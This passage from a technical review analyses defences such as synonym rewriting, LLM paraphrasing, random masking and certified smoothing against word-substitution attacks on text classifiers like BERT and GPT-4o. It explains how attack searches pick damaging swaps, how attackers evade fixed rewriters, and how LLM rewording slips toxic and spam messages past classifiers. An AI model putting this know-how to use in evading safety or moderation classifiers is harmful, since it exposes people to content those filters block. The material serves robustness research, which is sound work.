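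DISP can fail when it marks suspect words or when it replaces them. On the romantic comedy sentence, it replaced "impertinent" with "little" and changed the first word from "a" to "the", but left "odoriferous" in place. RoBERTa nevertheless classified the sentence as positive, with 79.3% confidence.

### One news item, three rewriters

Wang and colleagues show the effect of all three defences on one AG News item, which begins "Tabbed Browsing Flaws Detected" and reports a security problem in web browsers. The convolutional network classified the original as science and technology with 99.0% confidence. TextFooler replaced nine words, including "Flaws" with "mistakes", "features" with "hallmarks" and "Web" with "network", and the network then classified the item as world news with 54.2% confidence.

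DISP replaced the attacker's "other" with "the" and "warn" with "said". Neither replacement was the original word, but the network again classified the item as science and technology, with 56.6% confidence.

FGWS also changed two words, turning "hallmarks" back into "features" and shortening "spoofing", which TextFooler had not changed, to "spoof". The network's confidence in the right label was 61.5%.

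The paper prints three of the versions that Randomized Substitution and Vote produced, and they read worse than the attacker's text. In one, "puts users at risk" has become "blue users at risk". In another, the browsers' popular "hallmarks" have become "authentication". Yet the vote gave the right label with 93.6% confidence. Each version differs from the attacker's text in only five or six of its 35 words, far below the replacement rate of 60%. This may be because many of the chosen words had no synonyms on the list.

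None of the defences recovered the original text. The attack had pushed the text only just across the classifier's decision boundary, so even DISP's two small changes were enough to move it back.

Wang and colleagues also compared the three defences on BERT. These are the average accuracies over the same five attacks:

| Dataset | No attack | After the attacks | With DISP | With FGWS | With Randomized Substitution and Vote |
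|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.9% | 65.2% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| IMDB | 91.9% | 14.6% | 66.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 76.7% | 15.5% | 52.4% | 63.8% | 69.5% |

The paper gives an average of 92.8% for the first entry in the last column, but the five individual results average 91.7%. All three defences kept clean accuracy within about one point of BERT's.

The attacks did much less damage on AG News than on the other datasets, so the accuracies don't show directly how much each defence repaired. A rough estimate is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

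$$\text{share repaired} \approx \frac{A_{\text{rewritten}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

This assumes that rewriting doesn't change the labels of any other texts. For Randomized Substitution and Vote, it gives 89% on AG News, 96% on IMDB and 88% on the Yahoo questions. It gives 78% to 87% for FGWS and 60% to 67% for DISP.

Against TextFooler on IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 89.1% with Randomized Substitution and Vote, 83.0% with FGWS and 62.0% with DISP. Si and colleagues' retrained model had reached 77% without any rewriting. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups attacked different copies of BERT, but it suggests that DISP's learned repairs may have helped no more on these reviews than retraining with a new random seed would have.

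Randomized Substitution and Vote beat FGWS by a modest 3 to 7 points in the static test. The lead was far larger when Wang and colleagues let the attacker query the protected system, and FGWS gave little protection in that test.

### Language models as rewriters

A language model can rephrase a whole sentence, which synonym lists can't do. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by Li, Song and Qiu, moved toward such rephrasing. Their method makes several copies of a text, hides random words in each, and has a masked language model fill the gaps. They suggested that large language models could improve on it.

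In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) collected texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite them, and gave the results to BERT. BERT's accuracy on AG News was 81.3% with the rewriter. In the earlier paper's test, it was 19.4% without protection and 34.9% with that paper's masking method.

The result is much less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included the correct label, and an operator who knew that label wouldn't need a classifier. GPT-3.5 was given the altered sentence, BERT's wrong label and the correct label, and had to write a sentence with the same meaning that BERT would label correctly. Even so, BERT mislabelled almost a fifth of the rewritten texts.

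Moraffah and colleagues also tried two other prompts on AG News:

| Prompt | BERT's accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the correct label | 81.3% |
| Without the instruction to aim for the correct label | 78.0% |
| A plain request for a paraphrase | 52.7% |

They take the 78.0% as evidence that the method works when the correct label is unknown. But the paper describes the second prompt only as the first with an instruction removed, so the second prompt may still have included the correct label. Even if it included only the classifier's label and the fact that this label was wrong, that would be a large hint. It would rule out one of the four topics on AG News, and it would reveal the correct label on a dataset with two labels, such as IMDB.

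The plain paraphrase is the only one of the three that an operator could clearly use. If 19.4% is a fair starting point, it repaired about 44% of the damage by the formula above. By the same formula, FGWS repaired 83% of TextFooler's damage to BERT on AG News in Wang and colleagues' test. But TextFooler was weaker in that test, where it left BERT with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 19.4% in the other. The stronger attack may have made texts that are harder to repair, so these results don't show that a simple word list beats GPT-3.5.

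The printed examples, all produced with the prompt that included the correct label, show that a fluent rewrite can keep the attacker's words. In a story about an email scam, TextFooler had changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 kept this phrase and rephrased the sentence around it, and BERT then gave the right topic with 99.4% confidence.

In another example, the original item said that American consumer prices fell as a rise in energy costs reversed. The altered version said that the rise was "quashed", and GPT-3.5 rewrote this to say that prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. BERT correctly labelled the rewrite as business news, even though the rewrite had the cause backwards. Such an error need not affect topic classification, but it might matter for a misinformation filter.

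Moraffah and colleagues report BERT's accuracy on the original texts but not on GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. It is therefore unknown how rewriting ordinary texts affects BERT's accuracy.

### A rewriter that explains its changes

In *ExplainableGuard*, published in November 2025, Guan, Zhai and colleagues used DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They prompted it to check a text for suspicious characters, words, sentence structure and meaning, and return a cleaned version with a short explanation. The model under attack was GPT-3.5.

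The adversarial texts came from PromptAttack, which prompts a language model to alter a text instead of searching through word swaps, so the results are weak evidence about the attacks described so far. Guan and colleagues tested two versions of PromptAttack on three datasets of short texts. The rewriter reduced the average attack success rate from 37.3% to 24.2% for the basic version, and from 42.9% to 24.3% for the version that adds worked examples to the prompt, which left about 60% of the original rate. On SST-2, the success rate of the version with examples fell from 75.2% to 48.6%.

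The explanations show how the rewriter decides what to change. One IMDB review praises a film about child abuse, complains about the ending, and concludes "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner judged that "hate" didn't fit the rest of the review and changed it to "love". In another case, it deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a sentence that otherwise praised a director.

Both changes restored the original label, but only because the rewriter guessed how the reviewer felt. It might change an ordinary review that ends unexpectedly in the same way, and Guan and colleagues report no results on ordinary reviews. They evaluated the explanations only on successful defences, not on the rewriter's mistakes.

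### When paraphrasing repairs almost nothing

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), also published in November, reports the weakest results. In its attack, language models reword a harmful message until the classifier labels it harmless. The victims were GPT-4o and Llama 3, prompted to act as classifiers. As one of several possible defences, Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the successful adversarial texts, then asked the same victim to classify the paraphrases.

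The first paraphrasing prompt, taken from earlier work, failed completely. GPT-4o kept replying with a statement about the date of its training data. Sultana and colleagues replaced it with a single instruction, "Your task is to paraphrase the text provided by the user." These are the shares of adversarial texts that the victim then labelled correctly, with the range covering two versions of the attack:

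| Type of text | GPT-4o as victim | Llama 3 as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.6–40.0% | 16.4–21.1% |
| Other spam | 25.2–27.0% | 14.3–18.7% |
| False news statements | 1.9–10.0% | 0–1.4% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4–7.9% | 1.7–4.5% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 2.2–3.5% | 0–1.1% |

Some of these percentages are based on small numbers of texts. The 40.0% for spam messages, the highest in the table, appears to be 10 of 25 texts.

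Sultana and colleagues attribute the low figures for toxic and hateful texts to GPT-4o's safety training. A paraphraser that avoids offensive language will tend to tone a message down, which is the opposite of what the defence needs. The model is less likely to soften an advertisement, which may be why paraphrasing worked better on spam.

But when Sultana and colleagues inspected the altered texts by hand, they found that many of the toxic and hateful ones were already less aggressive than the originals, and that spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers. Classifiers that had played no part in the attack also accepted most of the altered texts. If a message is no longer hateful, the classifier may be right to accept it, but the table still counts it as a failure of the paraphraser.

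Even where the message stayed harmful, it probably contained fewer odd word choices for paraphrasing to remove than the texts in the earlier tests. TextFooler replaces only a few words in a sentence, with words like "opportune" and "hallmarks" that a rewriter can easily remove. In these texts, a language model had already rephrased the whole message in ordinary language, so a second paraphrase could change the wording again without making the message look more harmful.

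## Why a change of wording can undo the attack

In the static tests, rewriting repaired anywhere from almost none to 96% of the damage. Researchers explain the repairs in three ways. The adversarial text may lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change can push it back across. Its word swaps may work only in combination, so changing some weakens the rest. Or the rewriter may tend to use common words and so remove the attacker's unusual ones. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same text, but they lead to different predictions.

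All three concern a text the attacker has already finished. When the attacker's queries pass through the rewriter too, rewriting can also mislead the search.

### A text just past the boundary

Score-based and label-only searches tend to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, with a small negative margin. The original text usually has a much larger margin because no search has moved it towards the boundary.

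In the invented review, "The plot is dull and predictable" had a margin of 0.92 − 0.08 = +0.84, and "The plot is drab and foreseeable" had a margin of −0.12. Suppose, again as an invention, that rewriting shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.28. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then

$$P(\text{original flips}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-0.84}{0.28}\right) \approx 0.1\%, \qquad P(\text{adversarial text recovers}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-0.12}{0.28}\right) \approx 33\%.$$

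The same disturbance that corrects the label of a third of such adversarial texts makes the label wrong for one in a thousand originals. It does more harm to ordinary texts near the decision boundary, where a text with a margin of +0.12 would flip 33% of the time. A rewriter loses clean accuracy on these texts.

If rewording undid attacks only because the attacked texts were just past the decision boundary, even meaningless changes should repair some of them, as a new random seed did for Si and colleagues. Texts further past the boundary should also recover less often. At a margin of −0.5, the hypothetical rewriter would repair only 4% of texts.

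Adversarial texts all start out misclassified, so a disturbance that is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it can't repair more than half of them. But in the static results, the new seed repaired 77% of the altered IMDB reviews, and random synonyms with a vote repaired more. The disturbance must therefore raise the margin on average in these cases.

Rewording probably works partly because of how the attacker chose the swaps. When a search tries dozens of substitutes and keeps the most damaging one, most other words in the same place will do less damage. In the invented review, the attacker's two words have six alternatives, counting the originals, and all but "bland" restore the right label. Changing the classifier has a similar effect, because the most damaging swap for one copy of BERT is unlikely to be the most damaging for another.

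### Swaps that depend on one another

Wang and colleagues argue that rewriting works by breaking the interaction between the attacker's swaps. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, build a defence called RanMASK on a similar idea. It hides random words, which they expect will often leave too few of the attacker's words to fool the classifier. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ranking models, which put documents in order instead of labelling them.

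If an attacker has changed $d$ of a text's $h$ words and the defender hides $b$ words at random, the chance that all the attacker's words stay visible is

$$\binom{h-d}{b} \Big/ \binom{h}{b}.$$

If an attack changes two words in a 20-word sentence and six words are then hidden at random, the chance that both changed words stay visible is 48%. If the attack changes five words and half the sentence is hidden, the chance that all five stay visible is less than 2%.

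The strictest form of the interaction account, in which an attack fails if any of its swaps is missing, predicts more repairs than Wang and colleagues found. Their masking test hid 40% of the words and recovered half of the adversarial news items. If an item of average length had only three swaps, the test would hide at least one of them about 79% of the time. Many items must therefore still have fooled the network with a swap missing, unless hiding words also removed too much of the evidence for the right topic.

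The repairs also don't prove that the swaps interact. In the invented review, the attack lowered the margin by 0.84 + 0.12 = 0.96. A rewriter restores the right label if it undoes more than 0.12, or one eighth, of that drop. Swaps whose effects simply added up would therefore look just as fragile. To show interaction, a researcher would have to measure the damage from each swap alone and find that the total is less than the damage from all of them together, which the masking test doesn't do.

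### Removing odd words

One explanation for why rewriting can undo the attack is that it tends to replace rare words with common ones. Attackers' substitutes are often rare, while a synonym list sorted by frequency, a translator and a language model all tend to produce common wording. Rewriting should therefore raise the classifier's margin for the correct label again, even without any randomness.

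Suppose the hypothetical rewriter raises the adversarial text's margin by 0.28 on average, undoing 29% of the damage. The average margin after rewriting is then −0.12 + 0.28 = +0.16, and the text recovers with probability $\Phi(0.16/0.28)$, or 72%.

If this explanation is right, replacing words with common ones should disrupt the attack better than replacing them with randomly chosen related words, as it did in Mozes and colleagues' control. Rewriting should also do little against attacks written in ordinary language, which is consistent with Sultana and colleagues' results.

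Zeng and colleagues use the same idea to choose which words to hide. One version of RanMASK is more likely to hide words to which a language model gives a low probability, because those words are more likely to be the attacker's substitutions. This helped on the short sentences of SST-2 but made no significant difference on AG News, where they hid 90% of the words.

Restoration can't explain all the repairs, though. The random synonyms in Mozes and colleagues' control were even rarer than the attackers' words, yet a defence built on random synonyms did best in Wang and colleagues' static tests. A rewriter also doesn't have to recover the original word, as the translation of "opportune" into "timely" showed.

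### What a vote reveals

Voting over several rewrites helps to separate a thin margin from an upward push. If each of five independent rewrites gives the right label with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

Adding up the margins instead, as Randomized Substitution and Vote in effect does when there are two labels, exaggerates the difference further. For the invented adversarial text, the chances of recovery are:

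| | No average shift | Average shift of +0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 33% | 72% |
| Majority of five | 21% | 86% |
| Summed margins of five | 17% | 90% |

When the label is chosen by a vote over several rewrites, adding votes makes the label that most rewrites receive more likely to win. If rewriting only makes small random changes to the text's position, most versions stay on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, and more votes make recovering the correct label less likely. In Wang and colleagues' static tests, more votes made recovery more likely, so their random synonyms must have moved most adversarial texts back across the boundary on average. Starting close to the boundary makes that easier, but it can't be the only cause.

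Voting will usually help less in practice than the table suggests, because different rewrites of one text may keep the same damaging word, and their errors are then not independent.

### Misleading the search

If the attacker can query the classifier with the rewriter in place, a text that gets past a fixed rewriter once will work every time, even if it has only just crossed the decision boundary, because the rewriter always changes it in the same way. A random rewriter may change the text differently at the next submission, and a text that close to the boundary may then be classified correctly again.

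Random answers also make the search itself less reliable. Hoang and colleagues give a theorem about this for AdvFooler, their defence, which adds random noise to the numbers inside the classifier and leaves the text alone. Split the classifier into two parts, so that $h(x)$ is the output of a hidden layer and $g_y$ turns it into the score for the true label. For small noise $v$, with variance $\nu$ in each direction, the score is approximately

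$$g_y(h(x) + v) \approx f_y(x) + \nabla g_y(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

The importance score of word $i$ is the difference between two such scores, one for the text $x$ and one for the text $x_{-i}$ without the word. Each query draws fresh noise. The measured importance score is therefore approximately normal and centred on its old value:

$$I_i^{\text{new}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(I_i,\; \nu\big(\|\nabla g_y(h(x))\|^2 + \|\nabla g_y(h(x_{-i}))\|^2\big)\Big).$$

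The paper omits the squares on the two norms, which appears to be a mistake, since the variance of $\nabla g_y \cdot v$ is $\nu\|\nabla g_y\|^2$. The theorem covers noise in only one layer, whereas AdvFooler's algorithm adds it at every layer.

The noise matters most when words have similar importance scores. With two labels, a standard deviation of 0.28 in the margin corresponds to 0.14 in the confidence. In the invented review, "dull" had an importance score of 0.31 and "predictable" 0.14. When the attacker compares them, the noise in the query for the original text cancels, because both scores use it. The noise in the two deletion queries remains, and the attacker puts the words in the wrong order with probability

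$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-(0.31 - 0.14)}{0.14\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 20\%.$$

For "predictable" and "plot", whose scores are closer together, it is 27%. A long review has many words with nearly equal scores, so its ranking would change more. In one AG News item, AdvFooler's noise made "Yesterday" the most important word instead of "Airlines".

Noise can also make the attacker stop too early. "The plot is drab and predictable" has a margin of +0.10, but with the hypothetical noise, 36% of queries would return the wrong label. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label may be left with a text that the classifier usually labels correctly.

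The theorem applies to random rewriting only by analogy. Replacing a word is not a small step in a continuous space, so the linear approximation need not hold and the scores need not be normally distributed. The scores also need not be centred on their old values, because a rewriter that restores common words changes the average. Hoang and colleagues say that randomising the text makes the change in the prediction much harder to control. In their tests on AG News, random masking and random synonyms both changed the classifier's error more than noise in the hidden layers did. A fixed rewriter adds no random noise, but deleting one word may change its whole paraphrase and so still distort the ranking.

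Using more random versions of an input makes repair more dependable, but it also gives the attacker steadier answers. A defence should therefore improve with more versions if it works mainly by repair, and weaken if it works mainly by disruption. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) compared different numbers of randomly masked copies under attack. The defence tended to do best with a single copy and weakened as the number rose. The paper concludes that random masking mostly obscured the attacker's feedback and did little to make the classifier more robust.

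Voting can mislead the attacker's search even without noise. If every version gets the right label both before and after a swap, the vote count doesn't show the attacker whether the swap helped. Zeng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the votes go to one label. On AG News, the average entropy was 0.006 for SAFER, a defence that votes over random synonyms, and 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden. With 90% hidden, it rose to 0.587, which gives the attacker more information. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend summing raw scores to measure a method's true robustness, though they expect voting to help in deployed systems.

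### Guarantees for random synonyms

A certificate is a proof that no change of a permitted kind can alter the classifier's label for a given text. The certificates for random rewriting apply to a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the ordinary classifier gives most often over random versions of the text. For a random rewriter $r$, let

$$p_c(x) = \Pr[f(r(x)) = c].$$

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest $p_c(x)$. If the original and every permitted altered text produce nearly the same mix of random versions, their values of $p_c$ can't differ much. A certificate must bound that difference without trying every altered text.

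Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, obtain the bound from a synonym table. Their rewriter replaces each word $w$ with a random member of its set $P_w$, which may include $w$ itself. For each word, they find the smallest share of this set that it has in common with the set of any permitted synonym $w'$:

$$q_w = \min_{w'} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}.$$

If the attacker may change $R$ words, no label's probability can move by more than

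$$q = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{w_j},$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. The sets of a word and its synonyms must be equal in size. The true label may lose $q$ and its closest rival may gain $q$, so the certificate requires

$$p_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} p_c(x) > 2q.$$

Suppose the attacker may change every word in a 20-word sentence, where three words have overlaps of 0.9 and the rest have overlaps of 1. Then $q = 1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, and the true label must lead by more than 0.542. If all 20 words had overlaps of 0.95, $q$ would be 0.64 and no lead would be enough.

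Ye and colleagues get high overlaps by linking synonyms of synonyms into clusters. A word's set contains its 100 nearest neighbours in its cluster, or the whole cluster if that is smaller. All the words in a small cluster share one set, so the rewriter treats them identically and an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another.

Larger sets overlap more but include words further from the original meaning. With a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave a clean accuracy of 88.5% and certificates for 65.6% of the reviews. Raising the limit to 100 words increased the certified share to 81.2%, while clean accuracy was 88.1%. With a limit of 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

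With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews even if the attacker replaces every word. They estimated the probabilities by sampling, so the certificates are statistical. The main restriction is that the certificates cover only swaps from a synonym table, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler, which has a lower limit of 0.7, and BERT-Attack can both use words outside that table. *Text-CRS* (2023) draws closer synonyms more often and certifies swaps within a set distance between word vectors, which also limits the synonyms it covers.

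### Guarantees for random masking

RanMASK's certificate doesn't depend on a synonym table. The attacker may put any word, or any misspelling, in up to $d$ places. The defender keeps $k$ of the $h$ words at random and hides the others. Whenever none of the changed words is among those kept, the original and the altered text produce the same masked copy and get the same label. Only the remaining copies can differ, and their share is at most

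$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

Let $\beta$ be the share of these copies of the original that get label $c$. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of them to another label, so

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta.$$

The true label keeps its majority if $p_y(x) - \beta\Delta > 0.5$. Zeng and colleagues use a lower bound on $p_y(x)$ that holds with 95% confidence.

For a 40-word news item with 36 words hidden and five changed, $\Delta = 0.427$. The true label then needs a probability above 92.7% if $\beta$ is 1, but only above 87.3% if $\beta$ equals $p_y(x)$.

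Zeng and colleagues use the second, easier condition. They estimated $\beta$ for randomly chosen positions, found it close to $p_y(x)$, and used $p_y(x)$ in its place. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Copies that keep a word such as "great" are more likely to get the right label than copies that hide it, so $\beta$ is probably higher for the words an attacker wants to change. The published certificates may therefore be too generous. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would remove this problem, but fewer texts would be certified.

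With that qualification, RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any change to two. The AG News result required hiding 90% of the words. Clean accuracy at that setting was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when RanMASK hid 40% and certified against a change to one word. Under Li and colleagues' common limits, an attacker can change 30% of the words in an AG News item, or about 13 on average, well above the five that RanMASK certified.

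### Why free paraphrasing has no such certificate

Both certificates rely on knowing how the random versions of two texts overlap. SAFER gets this from its table and RanMASK from a count of hidden words. A paraphraser, however, reads the whole altered text, and one odd word may lead it to rephrase everything around it, so the paraphrases of $x$ and $x'$ may have no wording in common. An operator could sample both and compare them, but a certificate has to cover every permitted $x'$, and no table or count bounds the difference for all of them. A deterministic paraphraser has only one output per text, so the two outputs either match exactly or don't overlap at all.

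A paraphraser can inherit RanMASK's certificate if it sees only the masked copies, because identical copies still lead to the same distribution of labels, however it rewrites them. But it then has to write a sensible text from the few words left. *MaskPure* (2024), which hides random words and has a model refill them, uses a RanMASK-style certificate. On AG News, the certificate covered one changed word for the median text when half the words were hidden, and two when 70% were hidden.

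Newer work has extended the certificates, mostly to cover other kinds of small edit. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of masking them, which lets it certify against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Texts of different lengths can be compared because deletion can reduce them to the same sequence of words. The method deletes a larger share of longer texts, which can usually lose more words and still leave enough evidence for the classifier.

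Huang and colleagues report that the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50% and the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Just five more edits could account for the second increase, because with a 50,000-word vocabulary and a 200-word text, one more substitution can multiply the number of covered texts by almost ten million.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) masks or replaces random words to certify that a label stays the same within a fixed distance of the original text. *CluCERT* (2025) combines masking with similar replacement words, and its smoothing is meant for changes to a few words. Both measure the attacker's changes to the wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A faithful paraphrase can far exceed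 the distance limit because it replaces most of a sentence's words, while inserting "not" can reverse the meaning and stay within the limit.

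## Tests in which the attacker queries the protected system

A fixed rewriter and the classifier behind it together form another classifier, $g(x) = f(r(x))$, which the attacker can query to search for word swaps as usual. A swap that the rewriter undoes doesn't lower the system's score, so the search drops it and keeps swaps that still lower the score after rewriting.

Suppose a fixed rewriter only changes "drab" to "dull". In a static test it repairs the invented review "The plot is drab and foreseeable", because putting "dull" back restores the label "negative". In a live-query test, substituting "drab" doesn't change the score, so the attacker keeps the next most damaging substitute, "bland". "The plot is bland and foreseeable" also fools the classifier, and the attacker finds it within the same ten queries.

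A fixed rewriter therefore has to repair nearly every adversarial text that the attacker can find. If it has an independent 80% chance of repairing each one, an attacker who finds ten has a chance of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, that at least one still fools the classifier.

Random rewriting makes the system's answers inconsistent, which misleads the attacker's search and also complicates the test. If 1% of the random versions of an ordinary text get the wrong label, 100 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong label, and the researcher has to decide whether such an error counts as a successful attack.

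### A rewriter trained on attacks

Gupta and colleagues call their trained T5 rewriter ATINTER, short for Adversarial Text Interceptor and Rewriter. One of their examples begins with "an already thin story boils down to surviving invaders", which BERT labels negative with 0.70 confidence. The attack changes "thin" to "lean", which lowers the confidence to 0.55, and then "boils" to "boiled", which makes BERT label the sentence positive. If $x$ is the original and $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_k$ are the successive altered versions, the rewriter $T$ learns

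$$T(\hat x_i) = x \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad T(x) = x.$$

Gupta and colleagues include the intermediate versions because each already lowers confidence in the true label. These versions also resemble the texts an attacker submits during a search. If the rewriter turns all of them back into the original, confidence never falls, so a greedy search finds no swap worth keeping.

The paper doesn't explicitly state that the attacker's queries passed through the rewriter, but the query counts imply it. With ATINTER in place, TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 95.4 to 136.7 on SST-2 and from 334.1 to 520.0 on AG News. If the attack had run against BERT alone, as in a static test, the counts would have stayed the same.

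The table gives adversarial accuracy, the share of correctly classified texts that are still classified correctly under attack, before and after Gupta and colleagues added the rewriter. DeepWordBug changes only characters, while TextBugger changes characters and words.

| Attack | SST-2 | Other short film reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% → 24.0% | 10.7% → 21.1% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
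| PWWS | 13.4% → 22.9% | 18.7% → 26.4% | 43.2% → 63.9% |
| BAE | 33.9% → 34.2% | 38.4% → 38.6% | 84.8% → 87.3% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% → 40.5% | 37.3% → 45.7% | 47.7% → 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% → 25.3% | 22.3% → 32.5% | 38.9% → 49.7% |

ATINTER protects most news items from TextFooler, but the attack still succeeds on about three quarters of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. ATINTER was trained only on TextFooler's synonym substitutions, but it also helps modestly against misspellings, so some of what it learned carries over.

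ATINTER gives almost no protection against BAE on film reviews. On SST-2, TextFooler needed 43% more queries with the rewriter in place, while BAE needed 60.4, the same as without it. Three of the five other defences tested did better against BAE on that dataset. Gupta and colleagues suggest that BAE's substitutes, which come from a masked language model, differ too much from those in ATINTER's training data. The substitutes may also read so naturally that ATINTER leaves them unchanged, as it has learned to do with ordinary text. And if BAE reverses the sentiment of many reviews, as readers' answers suggest, a rewriter that preserves meaning can't restore their original labels.

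A larger rewriter helps considerably. Averaged over the five attacks on SST-2, BERT's adversarial accuracy was 20.4% without a rewriter and 21.9% with a T5 of 60 million parameters. It rose to 29.4% with 220 million parameters (the size used in the table above), 37.8% with 770 million and 45.9% with 3 billion, a gain of about 8 points for each roughly fourfold increase in size. With the largest version, adversarial accuracy under BAE also rose, to 42.7%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout.

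The rewriter can also protect classifiers it wasn't trained with. The SST-2 version, trained on attacks against BERT, raised adversarial accuracy under TextFooler for three relatives of BERT: from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT, and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. Gupta and colleagues think this works because attacks on different classifiers tend to make similar changes to the same dataset.

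The SST-2 rewriter had more mixed results on other datasets. On the other film reviews, adversarial accuracy reached 29.3%, better than the 21.1% with the rewriter trained on those reviews, probably because SST-2 supplied far more training examples. On AG News it reached 30.8%, well short of the 73.0% with a rewriter trained on news. On MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

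Gupta and colleagues also made artificial training data by replacing 15% of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with nearby words. A rewriter trained only on these sentences reached just 9.6% on SST-2 under TextFooler. Training on them first and then on real attacks raised the result from 24.0% to 26.5%. Random substitutions apparently aren't enough without examples of the damaging swaps that an attack selects.

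Li, Zhou and colleagues later tested ATINTER alongside their own defence in *DiffuseDef* (2024). On AG News, they report accuracy under attack of 68% for TextFooler, 59% for TextBugger and 81% for BERT-Attack. Multiplying Gupta and colleagues' adversarial accuracies by their clean accuracy gives 69% for TextFooler, 61% for TextBugger and 83% for BAE. The average query counts also agree to within 6%.

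The match is suspicious, even though it looks like a successful replication, because the later test was supposed to use stricter attack limits and BERT-Attack instead of BAE. Li, Zhou and colleagues may have run ATINTER under the settings of its original paper. If so, its results aren't comparable with those of the other defences in their table.

ATINTER's result on IMDB is much weaker, with 25% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 7.7% for BERT alone. All of its accuracies under attack on the two datasets are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of 100 texts and an uncertainty of about nine points either way. Even with that uncertainty, ATINTER clearly protected a smaller share of long reviews than of news items.

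### Fixed and random synonym replacement

Wang and colleagues ran static and live-query tests of both FGWS, which always replaces rare words with the same common ones, and their own Randomized Substitution and Vote, which combines 25 random versions. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on AG News, with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. These are its accuracies under attack:

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, live | Randomized Substitution and Vote, static | Randomized Substitution and Vote, live |
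|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA (label-only) | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

The paper gives two figures for TextFooler without a defence, 24.8% in its main table and 34.8% in the table of live-query results. The second is probably a misprint, because the other four figures without a defence are the same in both tables, and the main table's average is correct only with 24.8%.

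FGWS prevented about 73% of the network's accuracy loss in the static test, averaged over the five attacks, and about 20% in the live-query test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can evade FGWS by using common words. TextFooler doesn't have to choose common words deliberately, because FGWS undoes many of the rare substitutes and the search keeps the substitutes that still work. Mozes and colleagues had found that attacks restricted to common words are weaker, which may be why FGWS still helps a little.

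Randomized Substitution and Vote loses only about one point on average when the attacker can query it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty in each answer, which makes it hard for the attacker's search to find good swaps. The contrast with FGWS fits that explanation, but Randomized Substitution and Vote also replaces most words, while FGWS replaces only rare ones, so the test can't show how much of the protection comes from random answers alone.

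The choice of synonyms may also have helped. Randomized Substitution and Vote takes them from WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors, the same sources that PWWS and TextFooler use. The random versions will therefore often replace an attacker's word with one that the attacker had considered and found less damaging. An attacker who used a different source of synonyms might do better.

### Masking and refilling

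In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker also queries the whole mask-and-refill system. The same BERT model fills the gaps in masked copies of the input and classifies the refilled copies, and the system averages their confidence scores.

The results depend heavily on how many substitutes the attacker may try for each word. These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler:

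| Dataset | Substitutes per word | BERT alone | With masking and refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| AG News | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| IMDB | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% |

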